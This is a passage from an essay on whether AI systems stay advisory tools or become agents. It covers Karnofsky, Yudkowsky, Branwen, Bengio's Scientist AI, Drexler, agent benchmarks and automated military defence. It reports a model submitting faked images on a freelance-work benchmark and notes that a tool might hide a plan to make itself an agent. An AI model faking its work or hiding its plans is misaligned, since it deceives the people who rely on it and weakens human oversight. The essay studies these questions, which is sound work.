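Karnofsky answered that software developers had solved similar problems many times. He gave the example of Google Maps, which displays its results as a map anyone can read, though nobody could follow the raw calculations. Yudkowsky countered with the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good displays even for that, but neither of them had checked.

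Yudkowsky had better evidence about what people do with software. Karnofsky had argued that nearly all software advises its users and leaves the action to them. Yudkowsky's counterexamples included computers that reallocate their memory without asking, cars that adjust their own fuel mixture, factory robots that move parts, and high-frequency trading. He suggested that people overestimate the share of advisory software because it is the kind they see. He argued that in most cases human advice is too expensive or adds too little for designers to include it. He added that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" building Google Maps. Some of the people best able to let software act on its own advice were therefore already drawn to doing so, though Karnofsky had expected little temptation.

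Yudkowsky's examples are all compatible with one of Karnofsky's claims from 2011, that people connect software to something that acts only when they are "very confident in the safety of doing so". Memory allocation, for instance, is a narrow task that engineers have tested for decades, and a mistake rarely hurts anyone. But confidence is a poor safeguard. Knight Capital's chief executive was confident enough in the firm's controls to certify them a few months before its router nearly destroyed the company.

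Karnofsky's development plan also ended in automation. He illustrated it with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Developers would write a program that calculates AIXI's best policy and prints it, examine the policy, and adjust the program until the result looked safe. They would then carry out the policy by other means and repeat the process until they trusted it, "at which point more automation may be called for". Yudkowsky objected that the examination would fail because nobody could read AIXI's internal picture of the world. But the two men were closer than they seemed on whether a trusted tool should eventually become more of an agent.

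### Advice to use the tool as an agent

In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. He imagined a tool that looks for the best plan within its owner's resources, which include money, energy, influence and the tool itself. Because the tool may be the most capable thing the owner has, the best plan for almost any goal may be to turn it into an agent with that goal.

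A haulage company might ask a tool AI for the cheapest way to run 400 lorries. Under one plan, a dispatcher reads a new timetable every morning. Another plan connects the program to the lorries' navigation screens so that it can reroute them whenever traffic builds up. If the connection saves more fuel, a tool that ranks plans accurately will put that one first. The word "want" in Armstrong's title is therefore stronger than his basic argument requires, because the tool only has to compare plans well and count its own abilities among the means available.

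Armstrong noted that the plan need not mention agents. It might involve copying the software into another design, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. He also suggested that some tools might conceal this part of a plan, but that depends on the preferences their makers programmed into them, and it brings the argument back towards an AI that deceives its keepers.

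The company could forbid any plan that gives the program control of something. That would work for the lorries, because someone can see the connection on a diagram. A rule that also excludes hiring a contractor who installs similar software would be harder to write, and the company would have to accept a more expensive timetable. In the comments, a reader asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time", and nobody there had a good answer.

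### Unsafe as a tool, or unlikely to remain one

Critics of tool AI often merged two separate objections. The first is that a tool may be dangerous even when it only gives advice, because it misinterprets the question, produces plans that nobody can check, or has a malicious owner. The second is that the owner of a perfectly safe tool may turn it into an agent.

Yudkowsky argued mainly that advice can be dangerous. He showed that Karnofsky's program left its hardest parts unspecified, but not that those parts must fail, and he allowed that a planning tool might turn out to be the right design. Karnofsky could also reply that an agent built from the same parts would have the same faults, with no person to stop a bad plan from being carried out. That seems a fair defence, except where having a person review the plans creates false confidence.

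Tallinn's master program shows how easily an owner could turn a tool into an agent, and Karnofsky came close to conceding this. It doesn't show that owners would want to. Tallinn gave competitive pressure as a reason in one sentence, and Karnofsky dismissed it by forecasting a single winner. The trading firms are evidence for Tallinn's view, but they used narrow programs in a business where milliseconds decide who makes money. Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would also be more intelligent than tools, which would give owners another reason to convert their tools even where speed matters less.

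Better engineering would help prevent dangerous advice, but it might make conversion more likely. If a tool is wrong one time in ten, a manager has good reason to read every plan it produces. After a thousand sound, well-explained plans, the manager's boss may question whether the manager still needs to read them.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) reported that he had moved from scepticism about work on AI risk to supporting it. He had guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. After getting to know more of these experts, he found that many had not thought much about the risks.

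Karnofsky gave his reasons at greater length in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he wrote while helping to lead the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He had not seen any AI researchers use an argument like his. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for the results of its actions. He thought this method might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. A program that learns to steer a robot this way may go straight from camera image to movement, without producing a forecast that a person could read first. His 2012 proposal relied on displaying a separate calculation, which such a program might not have. He had also come to think that making such programs transparent would be extremely hard.

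He did not give up on tools entirely, but he now thought the approach was more likely to prove infeasible. His technical reasons were about what engineers can build, and he did not say he had changed his mind about what owners would choose. These questions are connected, because developers in a hurry will tend to build whatever is easier.

Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he strongly rejected the common view of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right, the competitive pressure that Tallinn described is only part of why developers hurry, and some would hurry without it.

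### Scientist AI

The idea of an AI that only answers questions returned in 2025 with a much better-known advocate, Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it.

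Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a user asks whether a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, it might answer 70%. Karnofsky's program looked for the action that best served the user's goal, whereas Scientist AI estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it.

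They also tried to prevent the system from influencing the world through its forecasts. The system can predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no effect on anything. This directly addresses the case of the patient whose suicide fulfils the prognosis, because the forecast would have to be right for a patient who never heard it.

People could use Scientist AI for research, including research on how to build even more capable AI safely. Bengio and colleagues also wanted it to serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build despite the risks. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit that people have set, such as 1 in 10,000. This check could work faster than any human approver. It would make delegation safer but wouldn't reduce it, because people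 would still be left out of the individual decisions.

The blog post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* revived Armstrong's objection. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. Scientist AI could give that answer truthfully and without having a goal, and a hospital or drug company would then have to decide whether to follow it.

Demand for agents was a more immediate problem. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio attributed the rapid growth of agentic abilities partly to the commercial value of automating human tasks. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". His next research step after the guardrail was therefore an agentic Scientist AI.

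Bengio's method closely resembles the program of 2011. Once developers have an honest predictor, they can ask it for the probability that a given action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Asking this about many actions gives them a rule for choosing among them, and the predictor becomes part of an agent. Tallinn had described such a loop as how somebody might carelessly ruin a safe oracle. Bengio wants to build it on purpose, including the safety goal and modifying the training in a way he believes would preserve the mathematical guarantees. He had not yet published the mathematics when he gave the interview.

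Bengio's Scientist AI, the best-known proposal for a non-agentic AI, acquired an agentic version in little more than a year, and Bengio said this was because people want agents. Tallinn would have predicted this outcome, though one research programme is weak evidence about a whole industry. Karnofsky's expectation that a single owner would be far ahead of everyone else also looks weaker. Bengio said the leading companies were competing fiercely and were so preoccupied with keeping up that they focused on small changes to their existing methods. Wiblin suggested to him that a company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the idea failed.

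Critics doubt that the method would be as sound in practice as in theory, or that it would arrive in time to matter. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop it, had raised about $35 million, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Even if the method works, Bengio's guarantee covers only harm that the AI would do of its own accord. Somebody could still remove the guardrail or use an obedient system to seize power. Bengio had come to think such a seizure of power more likely than an accidental loss of control. Karnofsky had feared owners who would misuse AI in this way in 2011. He had suggested security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and Bengio now wants a treaty on how countries will develop advanced AI and what they will not use it for.

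## Gwern Branwen's 2016 case that agents outcompete tools

Tallinn had predicted in a single sentence that competition would push owners to stop waiting for people. Gwern Branwen developed the idea into a full argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), an essay he has continued to revise. He argued against Karnofsky's proposal and gave two reasons to expect tools to lose to agents. Agents would be worth more to their owners because they finish the job, and they would be more intelligent because being able to choose actions helps a system learn and reason.

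If agents are only more profitable than tools, a careful owner can keep a tool, accept a lower income and still get the best advice available. But if agents are also more intelligent, keeping a tool also means getting worse advice.

### Results instead of advice

Branwen's economic argument starts from the results people want from software. Someone who opens a map application wants to be at their destination, and would happily skip the drive. An investor wants profit, and has little use for even an excellent tip about a share that will be underpriced for a few microseconds. Branwen concluded that autonomous agents "are what we and the free market want", and that people settle for tools only while agents are considerably worse.

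His best commercial example is YouTube. Its recommendation software used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. YouTube moved to a system based on reinforcement learning, which takes into account how a recommendation changes what the viewer does afterwards. In a May 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it the site's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that "we can really lead the users toward a different state". The new software still only displayed a list of videos, but it now selected them for their effect on viewers. YouTube made this change by replacing a ranking program with a more profitable one, and no one there had to decide to release an AI.

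Branwen allowed that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, although "the pressure will always be there". He probably overstates how often people want only the result. Advice remains useful when people discover their preferences in the course of choosing. A couple looking for a house, for example, may not know what they want until they have seen several, so a program that bought the best one for them would serve them poorly.

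### Amdahl's law

A person in the loop also causes delay. To show how much this matters, Branwen used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

However large *s* becomes, the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − p), because the other parts take as long as they did before.

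Suppose a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision. Then *p* is 0.5 and the limit on the speedup is 1/0.5, or 2, so even infinitely fast computers would only double the pace. Branwen called this "a crippling disadvantage" for a high-frequency trader.

If the machine takes one second and the person takes sixty, each decision takes 61 seconds. An infinitely fast machine would reduce this to 60 seconds, a gain of less than 2%. Removing the person would reduce it to one second, which is 61 times faster. The next table keeps the person at 60 seconds and varies the machine's time.

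| Machine's time per decision | Gain from a machine ten times faster | Gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10 seconds | 1.15 times | 7 times |
| 1 second | 1.015 times | 61 times |
| 0.1 seconds | 1.0015 times | 601 times |

As the machine improves, further improvements add almost no value, and removing the person becomes increasingly attractive. Branwen thought an owner might eventually accept an AI that was worse than the person in many ways, as long as it was much faster or cheaper.

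The calculation assumes that the machine waits for the person every time, which an owner can often avoid. If the person checks one decision in a hundred, the average falls to 1.6 seconds, 38 times faster than checking them all, but the other 99 take effect before anyone has looked at them. Amdahl's law also measures only time, not whether the person's minute makes the decision any better.

### Human and computer chess teams

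Branwen used chess to argue that the person in a human-AI team eventually makes it perform worse. In "advanced chess", each side is a human player with a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Through the late 1990s and early 2000s, successful players, some of them not grandmasters, let the program do most of the playing but still helped considerably by choosing among its suggested moves. From around 2007, by Branwen's account, human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Human players now mostly prepare openings before the game.

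For about a decade, a person and a tool together were the strongest player available, but they then lost that position. Branwen dates the change only roughly and cites no match results, but the pattern is plausible, because a person helps only as long as they have knowledge the program lacks.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case for removing the person. The rules define winning exactly, so no one has to judge whether the program is pursuing the right goal. A bad move loses only one game, and players can compare thousands of games to see whether human intervention helps. A company that asks an AI to improve its reputation has none of these advantages, and the person who reviews the plan may be the only one who can notice that the AI has misunderstood the request.

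Branwen made a similar suggestion about airliners, where human error now causes most accidents and where he thought the pilots' contribution to safety was unclear. This is weaker evidence, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which a pilot corrected a fault in the automatic systems.

### How choosing actions could improve thinking

The argument about intelligence is more original. Branwen pointed out that a system which learns or reasons has many choices to make along the way, and that it does better if it learns to make them well. He found such choices at several levels:

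- While working out an answer, a neural network can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, spend longer on hard questions, and consult an outside memory or database.
- During training, a program can select the examples from which the network will learn most, and decide how strongly the network should adjust to each one.
- A system can ask for new data. An image classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat needs more cats, and another hundred dogs will hardly help.
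- Software can search for a better design for the network, such as the number of layers, which engineers otherwise set by trial and error.
- A system can act in an environment and learn from what happens. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to professional level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

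A simple experiment shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose an engineer knows that a component fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,024 degrees and wants to find that temperature to within one degree. With fixed sampling, the engineer chooses all the tests in advance and has to test a component at every whole degree in between, which takes 1,023 tests. With adaptive sampling, each result determines the next test. The engineer starts at 512 degrees, then tests at 768 if the component survives or at 256 if it fails. Each test halves the remaining range, so ten are enough. Doubling the precision takes another 1,024 tests with fixed sampling, but only one more with adaptive sampling.

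This is close to the best case, because every test gives a clear answer and there is only one boundary to find. For more ordinary statistical experiments, Branwen cites gains of 50% or more over dividing the tests evenly. In both cases, most data repeat what a system already knows, so a system that can look for the informative exceptions will learn faster.

But the argument uses a very broad idea of agency. A network that concentrates on one corner of a photograph has made a choice in Branwen's sense, but it may only print a label for someone to read. Karnofsky's tool could use most of the methods on the list and remain a tool. The exceptions are methods that require the system to interact with the outside world, by requesting data, searching the internet or running experiments. An owner who uses these has to decide how much access to allow, and might allow access only to a sealed laboratory.

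Branwen would answer that many layers, rather than one sharp boundary, separate an algorithm from its environment, and that a system becomes more capable with every layer it can control. He used Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps. It displays routes, drivers follow them and change the traffic, and their phones then report the new traffic to Google. Google presumably also experiments on its users to get them to use the service more. Branwen suggested that the whole arrangement had become a "secret agent" with an obscure goal, even though its designers had built a tool. The example describes well how a tool can gain influence without anyone handing it over, but it stretches the word "agent" to cover almost any successful product.

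### The proof that an agent can match any tool

Branwen added a short proof, which he called trivial, that the best agent is never worse than the best tool. An agent can do whatever a tool can do, because it can limit itself to giving advice, and it can also act when that would do better. The tool's options are therefore a subset of the agent's, and the highest score in a set can't be lower than the highest score in one of its subsets.

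The mathematics is sound, but it compares the best possible systems, and an owner can only use the ones that training produces. Branwen stated two of the conditions himself. The agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

To see why the amount of data matters, suppose a tool can give ten kinds of advice, and an agent can give the same ten or take any of 990 actions. Each gets 1,000 practice runs, and luck affects the results. The tool can try every option 100 times and find the best one fairly reliably. The agent can try each option only once, and may settle on a bad one that happened to go well. Real training methods are more efficient, because a system can generalise from one action to similar ones, but a larger set of options is still harder to search.

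Exploration can also cause harm. A Go program can lose a million games against itself without hurting anyone, but a program that sets drug doses can't learn by trying harmful doses on patients. Practising on simulated patients helps only as far as they resemble real ones.

The proof also leaves out the cost of computing. Branwen conceded that a system that makes choices at every level is harder to build and can need far more computation to train, though he expected the performance gap to grow as hardware improved. Such a system is still expensive to run. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) described the model Anthropic released in November 2026 as worthwhile only at its high-effort setting, where it is very expensive.

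Even if an agent meets all these conditions, the proof concerns capability, not safety. It relies on the agent being able to decline to act, which doesn't mean the agent will decline when its owner would want it to. Extra options can't hurt someone who chooses well on their own behalf, but here the owner lives with the consequences of the AI's choices.

Suppose a tool earns a firm £100 a day. An agent earns £110, but on one day in a thousand it makes a £20,000 mistake that a human reviewer would have caught, so its long-run average is £90 a day. Branwen could fairly say that this agent is worse and that a better-trained one would avoid the mistake. But a firm that tried the agent for 90 days would have a 91% chance of seeing no mistake, and it would then conclude that the agent was 10% better. Competition pushes owners to act on the performance they have observed, which may not include the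 rare mistakes that make human review worthwhile.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology writer who had earlier proposed a form of confinement, offered the most developed alternative to Branwen's view. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he described advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. Customers care about the quality, reliability and price of a service. No service needs every ability, and a publisher gains nothing from a translation system that could also run a shipping line. When customers want something new, other AI services can develop a system for it. The collection might then do everything people expect of an AGI without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own.

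Many of Drexler's services are agents with bounded tasks, like a car that drives itself but does nothing else, so he was not defending tools in Karnofsky's sense. He also accepted that in financial trading and missile defence, anyone who refuses to give machines control may lose. He disagreed with Branwen about what he called strategic decisions, which have higher stakes, allow more time, and have less clear criteria for success. "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options," he wrote, so a leader who keeps the final choice gives up very little.

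Drexler also had an answer to the problem of delay, at least for basic research on AI technology. He distinguished people who participate in a process, and may hold it up, from people who set its objectives or monitor it for danger, which they can do while the work continues. Under Amdahl's law, people slow the process only where the machine has to wait for them, so a laboratory could automate its research fully and still have people watching. Drexler did not extend this argument to AI applications that act directly on the world. The Knight Capital case suggests he was right to be careful, because people were watching there too and did not stop the router for 45 minutes.

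Drexler wrote that a leader under time pressure could look over a menu of "presumably excellent options and make a quick, gut choice". That leader keeps the authority to decide but exercises hardly any judgement, and whoever or whatever drew up the menu has most of the influence. Drexler came close to identifying this weakness in his own account of strategic decisions. His expectation that senior people will hold on to their authority is quite believable, but it is less clear that this authority would still give them much influence after years of choosing from good menus.

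He thought general agents would have little practical value once good services existed, but that so many people wanted to build AGI that it would probably happen "unless actively prevented". If he is right, some people will build such agents out of curiosity or ambition, even where competition gives them no reason to.

### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disagreed with Branwen about where a system's intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compared large language models to forklifts, which make their operators stronger. The strength athlete Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram frame for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but he could outlift her with a forklift, and nobody would worry about the forklift's goals. He argued that a language model can likewise supply intelligence to its user without having any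 goals.

Developers create such a model mainly by training it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Barak estimated in the comments that this stage took 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5. A light "adapter", which includes further training on human feedback, then turned the predictor into a chatbot. He thought the imbalance was unavoidable because a model can make trillions of small adjustments while reading stored text, but could never make that many if it had to act and wait for the result each time.

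Barak accepted nearly all of Branwen's economic argument. He expected people to build agents, did not claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits, and did not insist on keeping humans in the loop. But he argued that agents would get most of their intelligence from a predictor that had learned without acting. Because many agents could use the same predictor, he thought a world of many competing agents was more likely than one with a single dominant AI.

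This makes voluntary delegation no less likely, and perhaps more likely. If training the predictor takes 99.9% of the computation, turning it into an agent takes only about a thousandth of the total, and people who could never have trained the predictor can do it. One commenter similarly wrote that a language model "can very easily be turned into an agent", and gave the example of AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompted a language model to plan and carry out the next step towards a goal.

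### From language models to agents

Language models are a good test of Branwen's predictions because they began as nearly pure predictors. They learned from text they had not selected, and they ran no experiments. They still became the most general AI systems anyone had built, which is evidence against the claim that high intelligence requires choosing one's own data and actions.

Branwen's explanation is that the text records what human agents did, so learning to imitate it is a kind of reinforcement learning from stored experience. He had been struck by how well GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could play the part of an agent. The explanation has some merit as a defense of his argument, but if passive learning from a fixed body of text also counts as agency, it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against him. Barak's description seems better on this point, at least for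 the models of 2023.

Developers' later choices fit Branwen's economic argument very well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gathers examples from 2025. That January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" within months. Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that learn a task from a single demonstration. Yudkowsky and Soares have every reason to stress this trend, but the companies' announcements were public. The two writers explain the trend as Branwen had, saying that users wanted agents and investors were excited about them.

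The way developers made the agents work also gives some support to the argument about intelligence. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed*, an essay in a technology newsletter, gave most of the credit to the kind of reinforcement learning that OpenAI introduced with its o1 models. By June 2026 the leading systems were making several of the choices on Branwen's list. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 adjusted how deeply and how long it reasoned about each request, used outside tools, and ran several subordinate agents in parallel. Barak's figure of 99.9% is therefore probably too high for current models. But developers applied these methods to models that had already learned a great deal by prediction, so the record supports a weaker claim than Branwen's, that agency has improved systems that had already become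 intelligent without it.

Drexler read the same developments as support for his own view. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, published in his newsletter AI Prospects in June 2025, he argued that so-called agentic systems are mostly general models coordinating specialised ones. His examples included Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, a 2026 issue of the newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credited Drexler with foreseeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one independent agent.

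Drexler deserves credit for that, since a customer can still buy a translation or a block of code without dealing with anything like the AGI of the escape stories. But he admitted that he had had no idea how strong and general language models would become. In a system like Biomni, a general model decides which specialist to use and what to do next, which is a large part of what Branwen meant by an agent. Drexler warned that a model that only coordinates others "could direct enormous AI resources" while having few abilities of its own.

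### How well agents do paid work

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents can complete freelance projects from start to finish. As the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026), it consists of 240 real projects from the marketplace Upwork in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The score is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

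In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Better models were only part of the reason. In the July tests, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it accepted the work or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other models had $50. This roughly matches Branwen's prediction that systems would do better because they can decide to keep working, check the result and try again.

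The index does not test his central claim, however, because it doesn't compare agents with people who use AI as a tool. An architect who corrects plans drafted by an AI might produce acceptable work on nearly every project, at a fraction of the usual cost. In July, Fable 5 working alone failed on more than four-fifths of the projects. The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI, and the AI reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI similarly reported that none of the six models tested on her organisation's own work met the standard it expects of an employee. Much paid work is still at the stage chess once went through, when a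 person could improve on the computer's result.

Speed is not a strong reason to remove the person from this kind of work either. The software developer Andrew O'Shei, in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026), noted that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a set of standard tests. If someone then spends five minutes reviewing the result, skipping the review would speed up the work by a factor of 50/45, or 11%, by Amdahl's law. At a wage of $60 an hour the review costs $5, so skipping it would cut the total cost by about a sixth. These savings are real but far smaller than the factor of 61, and a single bad error could easily cancel them. Firms have adopted agents mainly because agents save people work, which supports Branwen's point about wanting results much more than it supports his point about delay.

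The task takes much longer if a person has to approve every step. Suppose the agent opens files, runs programs and sends requests 200 times during those 45 minutes, and each approval takes 20 seconds. The approvals would add 67 minutes, so removing them would make the task about two and a half times faster. An owner therefore has a good reason to let the agent work undisturbed and review only the finished product. That is a sensible way to check an architectural drawing, which has no effect until somebody builds from it, but a much weaker check on an agent that can send e-mails or spend money, because the review happens after the agent has acted.

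## Missile defence, drones and the speed of military decisions

A five-minute review by the owner adds little delay to a task that takes an AI agent 45 minutes. A warship under missile attack may have less than half a minute between first sighting the missile and impact, so it could be lost before such a review was finished. Military writers had noticed this problem well before anyone argued about tool AI. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct.

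Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, thought war was moving beyond what human senses can follow. For most of history soldiers had fought enemies they could see and hear, and gunpowder only let them hurl things with more force. With radar, crews began to fire at marks on a screen. In 2000 a US Senate committee added $246.3 million to a defence bill to speed up uncrewed combat systems. It wanted a third of long-range strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within 15. The armed forces missed both targets by a wide margin. But for two decades navies had already been defending against missiles in the way Adams described.

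### Twenty seconds

The US Navy first installed the Phalanx on a ship in 1980. It combines a radar with a six-barrelled gun that fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute at incoming missiles and aircraft. The Navy says that the system can, on its own, search for, evaluate, track and shoot at a threat, then check whether the threat has been destroyed.

An example shows why a navy would want this. Suppose a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile 14 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 20 seconds. The radar needs 4 of those seconds to confirm that the object is real and work out its course. The ship's interceptor also flies at 700 metres a second, and it must hit the missile at least 2.1 kilometres out so that the wreckage falls short of the ship. The interceptor takes 3 seconds to reach that distance, when the missile is still 3 seconds from the ship,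 so the crew must launch at least 6 seconds before impact. That leaves 10 seconds for a person to decide.

In ten seconds, a person can press a button and perhaps notice that something looks odd. But interceptors can miss, so a prudent captain wants time for a second shot. If the computer needs 2 seconds to see whether the first shot worked, the first interceptor has to meet the missile 5.6 kilometres out. It takes 8 seconds to fly that far, so it must launch 16 seconds before impact, as soon as the radar finishes tracking, which leaves no time for a person to decide.

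| Seconds | One shot | Time for a second shot |
|---|---|---|
| From first sight to impact | 20 | 20 |
| Radar tracking | 4 | 4 |
| First interceptor's flight and the check for a hit | – | 10 |
| Last interceptor's flight and the safety margin | 6 | 6 |
| Left for a person | 10 | 0 |

Apart from the missile's speed and distance, these figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The machine's steps take a roughly fixed time, so every second lost reduces the person's time. A missile twice as fast arrives in 10 seconds. The last safe launch is then 4.5 seconds before impact, and a person has 1.5 seconds even if the ship fires only once. A single operator also has less time per missile when several arrive together, with 2.5 seconds for each if there are four of the slower missiles.

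Earlier warning helps just as much. If a radar aircraft spots the original missile at 28 kilometres, the person has 30 seconds to decide and still fire one shot, or 20 seconds if there must be time for a second. A navy can therefore restore time for human judgement with better sensors, at least until its enemy buys missiles that fly faster or lower.

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets and shells, has a little more time. Its radar can identify them up to 70 kilometres away, and it lets rockets pass if they are heading for open ground. According to Human Rights Watch, it sends a recommendation to an operator, who has to decide almost at once whether to fire. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) said that it can also run automatically on programmed settings while an operator keeps the power to intervene. If both descriptions are right, a setting determines whether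 the operator is in the loop or on it. People make most of the judgements when they choose the settings, which they can do calmly, long before any rocket is launched.

### An override measured in seconds

In 2012 Human Rights Watch looked at several such defences and found that human involvement, where there was any, meant accepting or overriding the computer's plan within seconds. The land version of the Phalanx, which the US Army took to Iraq in 2005, had reportedly intercepted more than 100 rockets and shells. An Army publication stated that an operator certified each target. The military writer P. W. Singer described the operator's role as a veto that had to be used within half a second, and said few people were willing to challenge the machine. Germany's Mantis could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target three kilometres away. Its operator only had to monitor it, and Human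 Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator could also stop it.

Human Rights Watch did not want to ban these weapons, which stay in one place or on one ship and shoot at munitions. It worried about the weapons that might be developed from them, and it pointed to the armed forces' own plans. A US Air Force planning document predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop" and that machines might make combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input".

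The ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen described the same planned move of humans from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Sotala and Yampolskiy used their account as evidence that people would give up control of AI by choice. Wallach doubted that the arrangement would work, and in Gizmodo's *The Case Against Autonomous Killing Machines* he called it "dubious to think that a human can always react in time".

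Watching is also hard to do well. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, reported an Air Force experiment in which people monitored a screen for small aircraft icons flying towards each other. Their accuracy fell by about 5% with each further ten minutes, to 85% after 40 minutes. A supervisor on the loop may wait weeks before having to act within a few seconds.

### Links, tempo and crews

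Missile defence explains why a crew under attack would let a computer fire, but not why an army would send out a machine to look for targets. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gave three incentives for doing that, only one of which is speed.

Sparrow, a philosopher who supports banning autonomous weapons, began with communication links. A remotely piloted drone sends huge amounts of data by satellite. That limits how many drones a country can fly at once, and the satellites would be among the first targets in a war between major powers. The problem is worse for submarines, which must keep silent in combat to avoid detection. An uncrewed submarine could therefore fight only if it made its own decisions.

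The second incentive is the speed of battle, especially in air combat, where a pilot has to combine information from several sources within seconds. Sparrow thought that eventually only autonomous aircraft might react quickly enough to survive. Some evidence for this came in 2020, when a program beat an experienced American F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights, though the program had perfect information about the pilot's position, which no real aircraft has.

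The third incentive for autonomy is that human crews get bored and cost money. Flying a Predator drone is extremely dull most of the time, tired pilots cause accidents, and crews need training, salaries and medical care. Schmitt and Thurnher cited an estimate that a single Predator takes at least 55 people to operate.

This third incentive is a weaker reason than it seems to let a machine choose whom to kill. A drone that takes off, cruises and lands by itself already removes most of the boredom and many of the accidents. Most of those 55 people are technicians, analysts and other support staff. The air force would still need them if a machine approved the shot, so automating that decision might save one salary.

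The risk of losing communications is a strong reason to give drones autonomy, but it has limits. Paul Scharre, a principal author of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, described them to diplomats in Geneva in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). He said that a drone without a link can still take photographs or strike a fixed target approved beforehand. A person could approve even an unexpected target over a connection as slow as a 1990s dial-up modem. Autonomy becomes necessary only when there is no link at all and the target moves, or the drone has to defend itself.

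Scharre added fear of rivals, a form of competitive pressure, to the list. No country had said it was building autonomous weapons, but each might start because it suspected the others of doing so, even if the weapons weren't any good.

### A war that nobody ordered

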